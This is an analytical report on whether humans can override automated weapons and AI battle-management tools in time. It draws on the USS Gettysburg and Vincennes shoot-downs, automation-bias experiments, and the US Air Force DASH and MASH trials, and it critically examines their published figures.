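Late on 21 December 2024, universal time, the Gettysburg was helping to defend the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against missiles and drones launched by Yemen's Houthi forces. As American F/A-18s were returning to the carrier, the cruiser's crew fired a missile at one of them, and the two aviators on board ejected before it hit. The cruiser's crew then fired at a second jet and missed. They also targeted a third but did not fire.

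The Navy released a redacted 152-page investigation in December 2025. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports its findings that the crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile and that their system had labelled the two jets they fired on "unknown" instead of "friendly".

Equipment contributed much more to this mistake than to the one on the Vincennes. Investigators quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* found that the ship's IFF equipment sometimes showed old information, failed to display secure replies or did not match replies to tracks. Link 16, a data link that can automatically share each aircraft's identity and position, had also been unreliable for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening. A plane providing radar coverage overhead had trouble with its radar, and the crew had reduced the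 cruiser's own radar coverage to let a helicopter land.

A new shift had taken over while the jets were returning and did not know about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). A missing reply would therefore have seemed stronger evidence of a missile than it was. Suppose, for illustration, that one approaching track in ten is a missile, missiles never send a friendly reply, and working IFF equipment misses only 2 percent of friendly aircraft. A track with no reply then has about an 85 percent chance of being a missile. If a fault makes the equipment miss half the friendly aircraft, the chance falls to about 18 percent. An operator therefore needs to know both what a sensor reports and whether it is working.

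Poor coordination added to the confusion. The Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Its crew took no part in planning that night's strike, and not every unit received the air-defence briefing. Observers on the cruiser thought all the friendly aircraft had landed. Its captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised to learn that strike jets had switched to air defence, and he raised concerns with his superiors.

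Investigators also blamed the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology and failing to voice concerns, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a "lack of forceful backup" among the causes, meaning that subordinates did not challenge the captain strongly enough.

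The investigators found that Hodges had low situational awareness and that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available. They called it "neither reasonable nor prudent". Fogarty's team had applied a less strict standard to Rogers, judging him mainly by what the crew had reported. The Vincennes also had correct information on board, so Rogers's decision might have failed the test the Navy applied to Hodges.

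Since the shoot-down, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Officials told TWZ that the IFF problem affected many ships and that the Navy had also started 15 training initiatives. The Navy has not published test results showing how much these changes reduce mistaken engagements.

### Stopping a missile already in flight

An override after launch has to work within seconds. Iran Air 655 travelled about two nautical miles between the first launch and the first hit, which took roughly 19 seconds at its recorded speed. This is an estimate because the published ranges are rounded. The investigation describes no attempt to stop the missiles.

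The first clear warning in the Gettysburg engagement came at 11.25 p.m., when a military lawyer with the carrier group noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a cruise missile, and someone said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The investigators found that the battle watch captain did not cancel the engagement or order "break engage", "hold fire" or "cease fire" for almost five minutes. TWZ also reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

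The crew fired both missiles between 11.25 and 11.26. A prompt order might have prevented or interrupted the second shot, but the published times are too imprecise to show whether the warning came before that launch. An order five minutes later could probably only have protected other jets.

It is unclear whether anyone disabled the second missile. Fox News reported in December 2024 that the Navy was investigating whether the Gettysburg had switched off the missile's guidance, and The Washington Times later reported that the missile "deactivated" before impact, without explaining how. The jet's crew told investigators that they accelerated, saw the missile's motor burn out and felt their aircraft shake as the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind. The missile then exploded in the water.

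Missiles of this kind normally keep flying after their fuel runs out, so the motor burning out does not show that anyone aborted this one. The jet's manoeuvre, a guidance problem or an action on the ship could each explain the miss. The case is therefore poor evidence that a crew can abort a mistaken shot, and the near miss shows how dangerous it would be to rely on being able to.

### What a protected corridor would have changed

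Neither investigation tested whether a fixed no-fire corridor would have prevented the shots, so the answer has to be inferred from the published facts.

Iran Air 655 was inside a civil airway 20 nautical miles wide, but the Vincennes's display showed the airway as a single line. This may have made a position a few miles to one side look more suspicious than it was. A safety envelope that blocked every shot into the airway would have saved the aircraft, provided the envelope used the recorded position and the crew could not override it.

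Such a rule could have been very dangerous. Civil airways covered at least half of the Gulf, and Iranian military aircraft sometimes followed them and used civilian transponder codes. Crowe pointed out that an attacker would probably prefer to fly in an airway. An aircraft 10 nautical miles away and flying at 385 knots would reach the ship in about 94 seconds. An F-14 dropping ordinary bombs would have had to come within 2 nautical miles, which would have taken about 75 seconds, but an aircraft carrying Maverick missiles could have fired from as far as 13 nautical miles away.

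A narrower rule could block shots only at tracks that were in an airway, sending a civilian code and climbing steadily. The recorded data met all three conditions. An attacker could imitate an airliner until the last moment, so the envelope would need to lift the block if the aircraft dived or left the airway. The block could still be lifted too late to counter a missile launched without warning.

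Fogarty proposed telling Iran that US forces would presume an aircraft crossing the Gulf to be harmless only if it flew above 25,000 feet. Crist rejected this because the International Civil Aviation Organization was already dealing with the matter. The height rule would not have protected Iran Air 655 on its existing route, since controllers had cleared it to only 14,000 feet. Fogarty separately recommended that airliners climb to 25,000 feet over land before crossing. That would have made the rule more useful, but flights would have been longer or less convenient.

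A protected route to the carrier would probably have blocked both of the Gettysburg's shots, because both jets were coming in to land. Like the corridors the Defense Science Board recommended after the Patriot shoot-downs, the route would not have depended on IFF. The cruiser would still have needed to know where the carrier was and which route its aircraft were using.

The outcome would also have depended on who could close the corridor. The cruiser's observers believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, so they might have closed it just before the jets arrived. Requiring the carrier to confirm that its last aircraft had landed would prevent this mistake, but a broken communications link could then leave the corridor open when an enemy missile appeared.

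A missile aimed at a carrier might take the same route as jets flying to it. Suppose 200 missiles approach from evenly spread directions and the jets' corridor covers 10 degrees. About six missiles would fly through it. If waiting for better identification reduced the chance of stopping each of these from 90 to 70 percent, about one more would get through. But the jets and many of the threats were coming from Yemen. If half the missiles used the corridor, about 20 more would get through. A single hit on a carrier could kill far more people than the four on the two jets.

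Planners could lessen this drawback by sending returning jets around to another side of the carrier, which would use more fuel. They could also protect only slow tracks, since a jet about to land normally flies much more slowly than a cruise missile. That limit would leave faster jets further out unprotected, and it could fail in an emergency. The second crew switched on their afterburners to escape the missile and might have accelerated out of the protected speed range.

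## Experiments on whether people override machines in time

An accident investigation can establish that a crew failed to stop a mistaken shot, but nobody can rerun the engagement with more time or a clearer display. Experimenters can repeat a task under different conditions, and because they know when the machine is wrong, they can count how often people correct it. However, most experimenters have tested students or members of the public at a computer, with no lives at stake and often no deadline for the final answer.

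To stop a mistaken shot, a person must notice the mistake, decide correctly what to do, and act before the deadline. A person can succeed at one step and fail at another. On the Gettysburg, someone noticed the friendly tracks, but minutes passed without an order to stop firing. On the Vincennes, the captain had time to hold fire but decided wrongly. If a person notices 90 percent of mistakes, judges 80 percent of those correctly, and acts in time on 70 percent of those, the override stops only about half of the mistaken shots.

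### Approval and veto

In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan distinguish "management by consent", in which a human must approve an action before the machine takes it, from "management by exception", in which the machine acts unless a human vetoes it during a countdown. The first puts a human in the loop, and the second puts a human on the loop. They report that Patriot's automatic mode gave operators about 15 seconds to reject the software's decision, which was too little time to detect a false track or confirm that an aircraft was friendly.

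Whether the operator must approve a shot or can only veto it affects which mistakes get through, even if the operator performs equally well in both arrangements. Suppose an operator answers before the deadline in 70 percent of cases, and 80 percent of those answers are right. If the operator doesn't answer, the weapon fires under the veto arrangement but not under the approval arrangement.

| | Approval | Veto |
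|---|---|---|
| Mistaken shots that go ahead | 14% | 44% |
| Necessary shots that do not | 44% | 14% |

A slow operator lets missiles through if the machine needs approval to fire, but lets friendly aircraft be hit if the machine fires unless vetoed. The example assumes that operators are equally careful in both cases, which may be false. Operators who must approve every shot have more to do and may start approving out of habit, while those who only have a veto may stop watching closely.

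None of the experiments described below tested the same task with both approval and veto. In the advice experiments, nothing happens until the person gives the final answer. This is closer to approval, so these experiments are weak evidence about how often a veto would come too late.

### Advice on unknown aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, each person had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. An adviser, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then usually gave a recommendation, and the person could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

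Participants changed 23 percent of their answers after advice. They switched more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well during practice. The predicted rate of switching after an AI's advice was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate what they know.

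Switching is not always a sign of automation bias. Participants got only 53 percent of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to want help.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Across all of these rounds, including those with correct AI advice, cadets switched to wrong advice 3.9 percent of the time and civilians 9.0 percent. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

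These figures understate the effect of bad advice, because such advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. If first answers were as accurate as practice answers (77 percent for cadets and 52 percent for civilians), wrong advice made cadets abandon roughly 10 percent of their correct answers and civilians roughly 35 percent.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds. They treat this as a sign of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. The figure is probably too high. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so cadets should have received AI advice in about 524 easy rounds. Their percentages are based on 516 rounds, which suggests that the count included rounds in which the adviser agreed with the cadet's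 first answer. A cadet who was right, heard the adviser agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected good advice.

The cadets did better, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of military education. They were better at the task to begin with, fewer than half of those invited took part, and the civilians had answered three years earlier. Identifying aircraft is a real air-defence job, but participants saw one still picture at a time and had nothing else to do. The time limit applied to the first identification, and the researchers do not report how quickly people corrected that identification.

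### Advice that people could not check

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that people deferred to a machine much more often. Participants saw eight aerial images in turn, each shown for 0.65 seconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile, with no deadline.

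| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed the decision on whether to kill | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct identifications before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct identifications after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The person and the machine together did worse than the person alone, although the robot had introduced itself as fallible. Participants never learned whether their earlier answers had been right, so they had little chance to discover that the robot's advice was worthless. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Deferring to a better judge is sensible, but they assumed without evidence that the robot was one. Participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", which Holbrook and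 colleagues interpret as a sign that they took the task seriously.

Holbrook and colleagues say the task does not resemble real military identification, and they did not recruit military specialists. But their participants had only a memory of a symbol to rely on, whereas the West Point cadets could compare an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide. In this respect the task is closer to air defence than the West Point test was, because a Patriot operator looking at a wrong label may also have little independent evidence to check it against.

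Cadets can also be persuaded when a question has no correct answer. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced a written dilemma with five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their choice, and 28 of those 30 changed again when the adviser then recommended protecting civilians. The robot and the human were about equally persuasive.

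Every cadet received advice, so it is unclear how many would have changed their minds just from being asked again. The experiment also tested persuasion rather than overriding a machine. But if officers' judgments can change this easily, their approval of a plan may depend partly on which consideration the software displays last.

### When the machine is usually right

A fielded battle manager should be wrong much less often than Holbrook's robot. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) tested a more reliable aid, a simulated facial-recognition system that was right on 72 of 78 pairs of faces. They showed the pairs to 129 US adults for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both photographs were of the same person. Participants knew the system's accuracy. They answered, saw the system's decision and answered again. The time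 limit applied only to viewing the faces.

The aid improved people's accuracy at every viewing time, and most when they had only two seconds. But people using it did worse on average than the aid would have done alone, and they often failed to correct its errors. An earlier version of the experiment with an easier set of faces showed the same pattern, but the effects were not statistically significant.

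For overrides to raise accuracy, they must correct more errors than they create. Let *m* be the share of the machine's decisions that are right, *c* the chance that a person corrects a wrong one, and *s* the chance that the person spoils a right one. The override helps only if

(1 − *m*)*c* > *ms*

With 72 right decisions and 6 wrong ones, human overrides reduce the total number of errors only if people are more than 12 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. Someone who overturned three of the six wrong decisions would have to overturn fewer than three of the 72 right ones. If the machine were wrong once in a thousand decisions, the ratio would have to exceed 999.

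This calculation shows why adding a person to an accurate system does not automatically improve it, but it counts all errors as equally bad. In air defence, preventing one friendly-fire shot might be worth several unnecessary delays, so an override can be valuable even if it lowers average accuracy.

Rare errors are also harder to notice, because people have less reason to look for them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more errors from automation bias when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from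 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

Having evidence to check does not guarantee that people will use it well. The radiologists had the mammogram in front of them, and although experience helped, even the most experienced group got more than half of those cases wrong.

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested automatic cues in a military sonar-style task. The cues did not improve alert people's detection or classification of undersea threats. Detection with the cues did not get worse as people tired, which may be useful on a night watch. But tired people became more confident in their false alarms, so a supervisor could not safely treat an operator's confidence as a check on the machine.

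False alarms from the software would cause a different problem, because each one takes time to check. Hua and colleagues note that people usually take five or six seconds to compare two faces when they are not rushed. If checking a track took that long, an operator with Patriot's 15-second veto could check two tracks in that time. With five alerts at once, the operator would leave three unchecked, even if every judgment was correct. Frequent false alarms may also lead people to doubt the machine, as Echo Battery's officers did after the F/A-18 shoot-down. Holbrook, Hua and their colleagues each fixed the machine's error rate in advance, so their results do not show how many false alarms it takes before people start to ignore real ones.

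### Supervising many weapons or robots

Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise automation, worked on the control of several Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight, a problem close to battle management. In a simulation by Cummings and Guerlain, operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles, with new targets arriving every two or four minutes. Their performance and situational awareness fell significantly at 16 missiles, at both rates. According to Cummings and colleagues, studies of air traffic control found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft. They warn that the results are narrow, and each condition in the missile experiment had only 13 or 14 results.

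Cummings also compared two displays for matching missiles to missions. One showed the details of each missile and mission, with a little filtering. The other used graphics and a search algorithm that narrowed the choices. In preliminary results, military users said the detailed display was too much work and the graphical one gave them too little detail to understand the problem fully. This is a serious problem for human override, because a summary that lets a person approve a plan quickly may omit the fact that would have made them reject it.

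Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested noticing almost in isolation. In two online studies with 34 people in total, participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones, then had to name the colour of the one drone that had vanished partway through. Changing the size of the swarm by two or four drones between clips had no clear effect on accuracy. Compared with clips where the previous swarm had been the same size, people did worse after an increase of eight or more drones and better after a decrease that large.

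Hunt and colleagues point out that software could detect a lost drone, so the clips test how well people can track many objects rather than a job they would really have. The sample is small, and participants had no decision to make about a weapon. Still, an air-defence crew should expect a sudden jump in the number of objects during a raid. Designers could add friendly drones to an operator's screen a few at a time, but they can't control how many attackers arrive together.

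The largest physical trial reviewed here was part of DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme (OFFSET). Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* In November 2021, two commanders took turns running missions in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, using up to 139 drones and 44 ground robots, plus simulated vehicles. Each commander wore a virtual-reality headset and gave orders such as "surveil this building" to groups of robots. Software chose which robots to send, and each robot planned its own route.

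The researchers estimated workload every five seconds from measures such as heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. They classed 3.2 percent of 12,181 estimates as overload, or about 32 minutes in 17 hours. In *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams told Mobility Engineering Technology that overload was frequent but lasted only a few minutes at a time.

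An entire air-defence engagement can last only a few minutes, so a low average is less reassuring for a battle manager than for a search of a town. The result also comes from just two people, who had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues took the visual part of the workload from an existing model instead of measuring it. The trial is good evidence that one trained person can direct a large swarm by giving it group tasks, but much weaker evidence that the person could catch a bad decision by one robot. The "hostiles" were printed tags that the robots looked up in a table, so the commander did not have to work out whether an unknown person or vehicle was an enemy.

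### Which remedies have worked

#### Training

The cadets and the experienced radiologists both resisted wrong advice better than their comparison groups. This is encouraging, but it does not show which part of their training or experience helped. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators. The soldiers ranked eight problems by the harm they could do, putting an incomplete understanding of the system first and automation bias seventh. This ranking fits Hawley's argument that crews need deep knowledge of Patriot.

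The low ranking for automation bias is poor evidence that it is rare, because people who accept a machine's output without enough checking may not realise they are doing it. The warrant officers who specialise in the system's tactics and technology were more worried about automation bias than the other soldiers were. Drzymala and colleagues propose seven kinds of training but do not test them.

#### Showing uncertainty

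The West Point cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The matched civilians switched at almost the same rate in both cases. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the researchers set the label independently of whether the advice was correct, so the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, and the label, though a reasonable cue, did not help the cadets judge the advice.

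A confidence label can help only if it matches the machine's real performance on the case at hand. General warnings worked poorly in these experiments. Holbrook's robot said it could make mistakes, and Hua told participants how often the aid would be right, yet people in both experiments accepted many of the machine's errors. A warning about the IFF fault would have helped the Gettysburg's new shift more than a figure for the equipment's average accuracy.

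#### Forced pauses

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust in an AI that helped people plan healthy meals.

Their own results give reason to doubt this. Participants had committed to an answer before the robot spoke and could take as long as they liked, but most still deferred to it when it disagreed. More time to think is of little use without new evidence, so a pause would probably help more if the operator used it to look at a second sensor or call another unit. A compulsory ten-second pause would also use up about a fifth of the 48 seconds the defenders had to decide about the fast track in the air-base example.

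#### Shifting work to the machine

Another remedy is adaptive automation, in which software takes over more tasks as the operator gets busier. Cummings and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which it improved performance and awareness and reduced workload. They thought that systems that read an operator's state from brain waves or heart rate were not ready for operational use, because the signals are noisy and vary greatly between people.

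Letting software handle routine work, such as monitoring fuel, could give an operator more time to check targets. It would be much riskier to let the software decide whether to fire, because it would gain that authority when the operator was least able to catch its mistakes.

#### Seeded test cases

Trainers can also plant errors and see whether people catch them. *The extended hollowed mind*, an article about knowledge and learning with AI, proposes recording how often users correct deliberately flawed suggestions and how long they spend checking. It reports no results for this proposal, but Hua and Dratsch both used planted errors to measure how well people performed. Neither tested whether repeated exposure to such errors makes people better at catching new ones.

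An air-defence unit could do the same in a simulator and record separately when the operator first questioned a track, what the operator decided and when the order took effect. A crew that always questions the track but orders a hold too late needs a faster control or an earlier warning, while a crew that never questions it needs a different remedy. The unit would need many trials, because a crew that stopped all 20 planted mistakes could still plausibly have a true failure rate as high as 14 percent. A crew that expects planted errors will also probably watch more closely than one that has seen the software make good decisions for months.

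## US Air Force trials of AI battle-management tools

Between April 2025 and July 2026, the US Air Force held at least five two-week trials in which air battle managers did part of their normal job with and without AI tools. The participants were professionals, unlike most of the people in the supervision experiments, but the enemy was simulated. Most of the published figures come from the Air Force's press office or from officers who ran the trials.

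Each trial in the main series, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), dealt with one decision. The Air Force has divided command and control into 52 such decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Software companies and a team of Air Force programmers built tools for that decision while battle managers tested them and pointed out mistakes. A larger trial in May 2026, called MASH (the M stands for "Multi"), linked tools for three decisions.

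| Trial | What the tools did | Developers | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Listed the actions that were possible, permissible and desirable, such as attack, rescue or resupply | 4 companies, 1 Air Force team | US and Canadian |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Ranked the available weapons for an identified target | 6 companies, 1 Air Force team | US |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Built whole courses of action, with routes, fuel, timing and supporting forces | 6 companies, 1 Air Force team | US, Canadian and British |
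| MASH, May 2026 | Did all three jobs in sequence | 6 companies, 1 Air Force team | US Air Force and Space Force |

In the air-base example, a DASH 1 tool would list what the defenders could do about the fast track, a DASH 2 tool would rank the interceptors, and a DASH 3 tool would add the radar aircraft and other support.

All these tools gave advice, so a human was in the loop. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Col. John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the trials, describes a human "on the loop" as someone who makes the final decisions after a computer has produced, sorted and ranked all the recommendations. By the usual definition, that person is still "in the loop", but sees only the choices the computer has put forward.

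It is also unclear how many of the tools were learned planners. Another officer on Ohlund's team said the companies used machine learning but also a lot of "solid coding" (Osborn, 2026, *Air Force AI Shortens Targeting Attack From 10 Minutes to 10 Seconds*). The Air Force has not named the companies or described how each tool worked.

### Comparing crews with and without the tools

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the method used in DASH 1. Battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with their usual equipment, which gave the Air Force a baseline. They then faced similar but not identical scenarios with the new tools. Average decision time fell to a seventh of the baseline. The software produced three times as many valid solutions as people did without it, with errors "on par with human error".

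Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the crews had already worked through one scenario before they got the tools. Giving half the crews the tools first would have separated the effect of practice from that of the tools. The developers could also adjust their software to the kind of problem on which the Air Force then scored it. In DASH 2 they often sat beside the battle managers during 45-minute simulations and changed the code in response to complaints. That is a good way to build software, but a tool may do less well on a problem its developers have not seen.

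The Air Force scored speed, the number of answers and their quality. It measured quality by counting the answers that were valid or, in DASH 3, "viable and tactically valid". It has not published the marking scheme, so outsiders cannot tell whether a plan that endangered a friendly aircraft scored worse than one that wasted fuel.

### Fast plans that would not all have worked

In DASH 2 the tools made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The Air Force again reported accuracy on par with people, but gave a percentage for only one tool, whose recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time. The estimated rate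 with one change to that tool's algorithm was more than 90 percent.

In September 2025 Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team, gave reporters a more cautious account. He said the software had produced ten plans in about eight seconds while people produced three in about 16 minutes, but its plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, General Claude gave the example of a plan that might pair a target with an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

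Both outlets say General Claude was discussing DASH 2, so this is the same trial the Air Force had praised. Official photographs show DASH 2 under way in July and DASH 3 in September. SIGNAL Media gives later dates, September and December, which could otherwise suggest a different trial. General Claude also mentioned having just visited the start of DASH 3.

General Claude said some of the software's plans were not viable, but not how many. The Air Force compared the software's error rate with that of people but did not publish the figures. The two accounts are compatible, because software can make mistakes as often as people do and still produce plans that would fail.

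The speed figures are harder to reconcile. Based on General Claude's times, the software was 120 times faster at producing a set of plans, and Breaking Defense calculates that it was 400 times faster per plan. Ohlund told DefenseScoop it was 16 times faster. Ten plans against three is also far less than a thirtyfold increase. The Air Force may have averaged over different tools or timed different parts of the job, but none of the accounts explains the differences.

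A separate check could help in cases like the cloud example. A rule blocking infrared-guided weapons when cloud hides the target would be simple to write and could run outside the planner, though it would still need an accurate weather report. General Claude said two weeks was too short to build in "all the checks and balances".

### The 97 percent figure from DASH 3

*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that in DASH 3, software generated courses of action in under a minute, and 97 percent of those from the best tool were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard.

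In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund gave several reasons why the AI tools did better than people. The trial deliberately put people under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. They had an hour and about 20 pages of briefing documents, including tables of how well each missile and jammer worked. Most had trained for air operations, and one junior participant had no experience of electronic warfare. Participants forgot or misremembered details that the best software retained.

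The software received the same documents, but the company with the 97 percent score had reorganised every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance into a form its tool could use. A fielded system would need someone to do that work whenever the data changed. The Air Force also compared the best tool with typical human performance and did not publish the average for all the tools.

A gap of 49 percentage points is unlikely to be chance, even if the Air Force scored only a few dozen plans. DASH 3 is therefore good evidence that well-prepared software can beat people at planning with a lot of new information and little time. It is much weaker evidence of how often the software would fail in service. If 97 percent meant 32 valid plans out of 33, for example, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in a thousand to one in seven.

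DASH 3 also left the weather problem from DASH 2 largely untested. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff added its effects by hand, such as by announcing that an airfield had closed. A tool that can replan around a closed airfield may still choose an infrared-guided weapon on a cloudy day.

Ohlund said his team had seen no hallucinations, or outputs the software had made up. The errors General Claude described, however, were omissions, and a plan can leave out something important without containing anything false. One operator, Lt. Ashley Nguyen, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. An incomplete plan is useful in battle management if the operator can see what is missing.

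Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan forces can carry out.

Col. Ryan Bell, an Army commander who had brought AI into every section of a brigade's staff, was less impressed with it for planning. He said in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) that large language models don't really understand three-dimensional space and so are "not good for developing course of action". Bell was judging from experience, without a scored comparison, and the brigade may have used quite different software. His view is still a useful contrast with a trial in which developers built tools for the task and prepared the data for them.

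### Three tools in a chain

MASH tested whether tools from different companies could work together. Henley, in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, describes the sequence:

1. The first tool recommended actions that the crew could take against a target.
2. The second ranked the weapons or other capabilities best suited to each action.
3. The third added the support that each pairing needed throughout the operation.

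Each simulation used three tools from different teams, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). An "orchestrator", software built by the Air Force Research Laboratory, passed data between the tools.

Capt. Adam Sochia, one of the battle managers, said the team had taken 50 minutes to an hour to complete a single tasking a week earlier, but completed five or six in that time with the tools. This is one operator's account, and the team had also had a week's practice. Ohlund said data analysis was still under way and early trends resembled the previous results. The Air Force has not published an accuracy figure for MASH.

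Accuracy matters more when tools work in a chain because errors can build up. If each of the three tools were right 90 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right in only 73 percent of cases. At 97 percent each, the figure would be 91 percent. An early mistake can also carry through to later tools, which may then match a suitable weapon to a target that should not be attacked.

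The accounts differ on whether the first tool had to identify targets. Henley says it recommended actions against a target, while Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the tools also identified and categorised "potential entities". The difference matters because misidentification caused the Patriot and Aegis shoot-downs. If the tools did identify targets, the published accounts give no error rate for that task.

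### Why speed and option counts do not measure safety

If a tool offers 300 options for a problem and 70 percent are valid, 90 are bad. A crew that produced ten options with the same accuracy would have only three bad ones. The extra options do no harm if the operator chooses well, but nobody has time to check 300. DASH 2's tools ranked their options, so the accuracy of the first few matters far more than the total.

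Checking also takes time. In General Claude's example, software made ten plans in almost 16 minutes less than it took to make three by hand. If an operator spent more than about 95 seconds checking each of the ten, the whole process would take longer than planning by hand. An operator who stopped at the first good plan would usually finish much sooner.

The risk in that case depends on two quantities. Let *v* be the share of the tool's plans that are valid and *c* the chance that the operator catches a bad one. If the operator goes down the list, accepts the first plan that looks right and never rejects a good one, the share of accepted plans that are bad is

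(1 − *v*)(1 − *c*) ÷ (1 − (1 − *v*)*c*)

| Valid plans from the tool | Operator catches none | Operator catches half | Operator catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 18% | 4% |
| 90% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 97% | 3% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The formula does not include the tool's speed or the number of options. A tool that is right 70 percent of the time, with a very good checker, is almost as safe as one that is right 97 percent of the time with no checker. The Air Force has published some values of *v* but none of *c*, and *c* may fall as tools improve because people tend to miss rare errors.

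Speed can still make a defence safer by leaving time to check the plan. The defenders in the air-base example had 48 seconds to decide. A plan produced in eight seconds would leave them 40 to check it, while one that took 16 minutes would be useless. But a crew can use the time saved to take on more tasks, as Sochia's did. If the share of bad plans stayed the same, a crew completing five or six times as many taskings per hour would approve proportionally more bad plans.

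### What the published results leave out

The trials scored plans as valid or invalid, regardless of how serious the consequences of an invalid plan would be. Suppose 3 percent of a tool's plans are invalid and one in ten of those would hit a friendly aircraft. That is 3 dangerous plans per 1,000. If 52 percent of people's plans are invalid but only one in a thousand of those is dangerous, people produce about 0.5 dangerous plans per 1,000. The tool would produce dangerous plans about six times as often as people, despite its far better score.

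The 97 and 48 percent figures in DASH 3 compare software with people working alone, so they do not show how often operators caught a bad plan. The published results do not include the quality of the plans people chose after seeing the software's advice, which a human override is supposed to improve.

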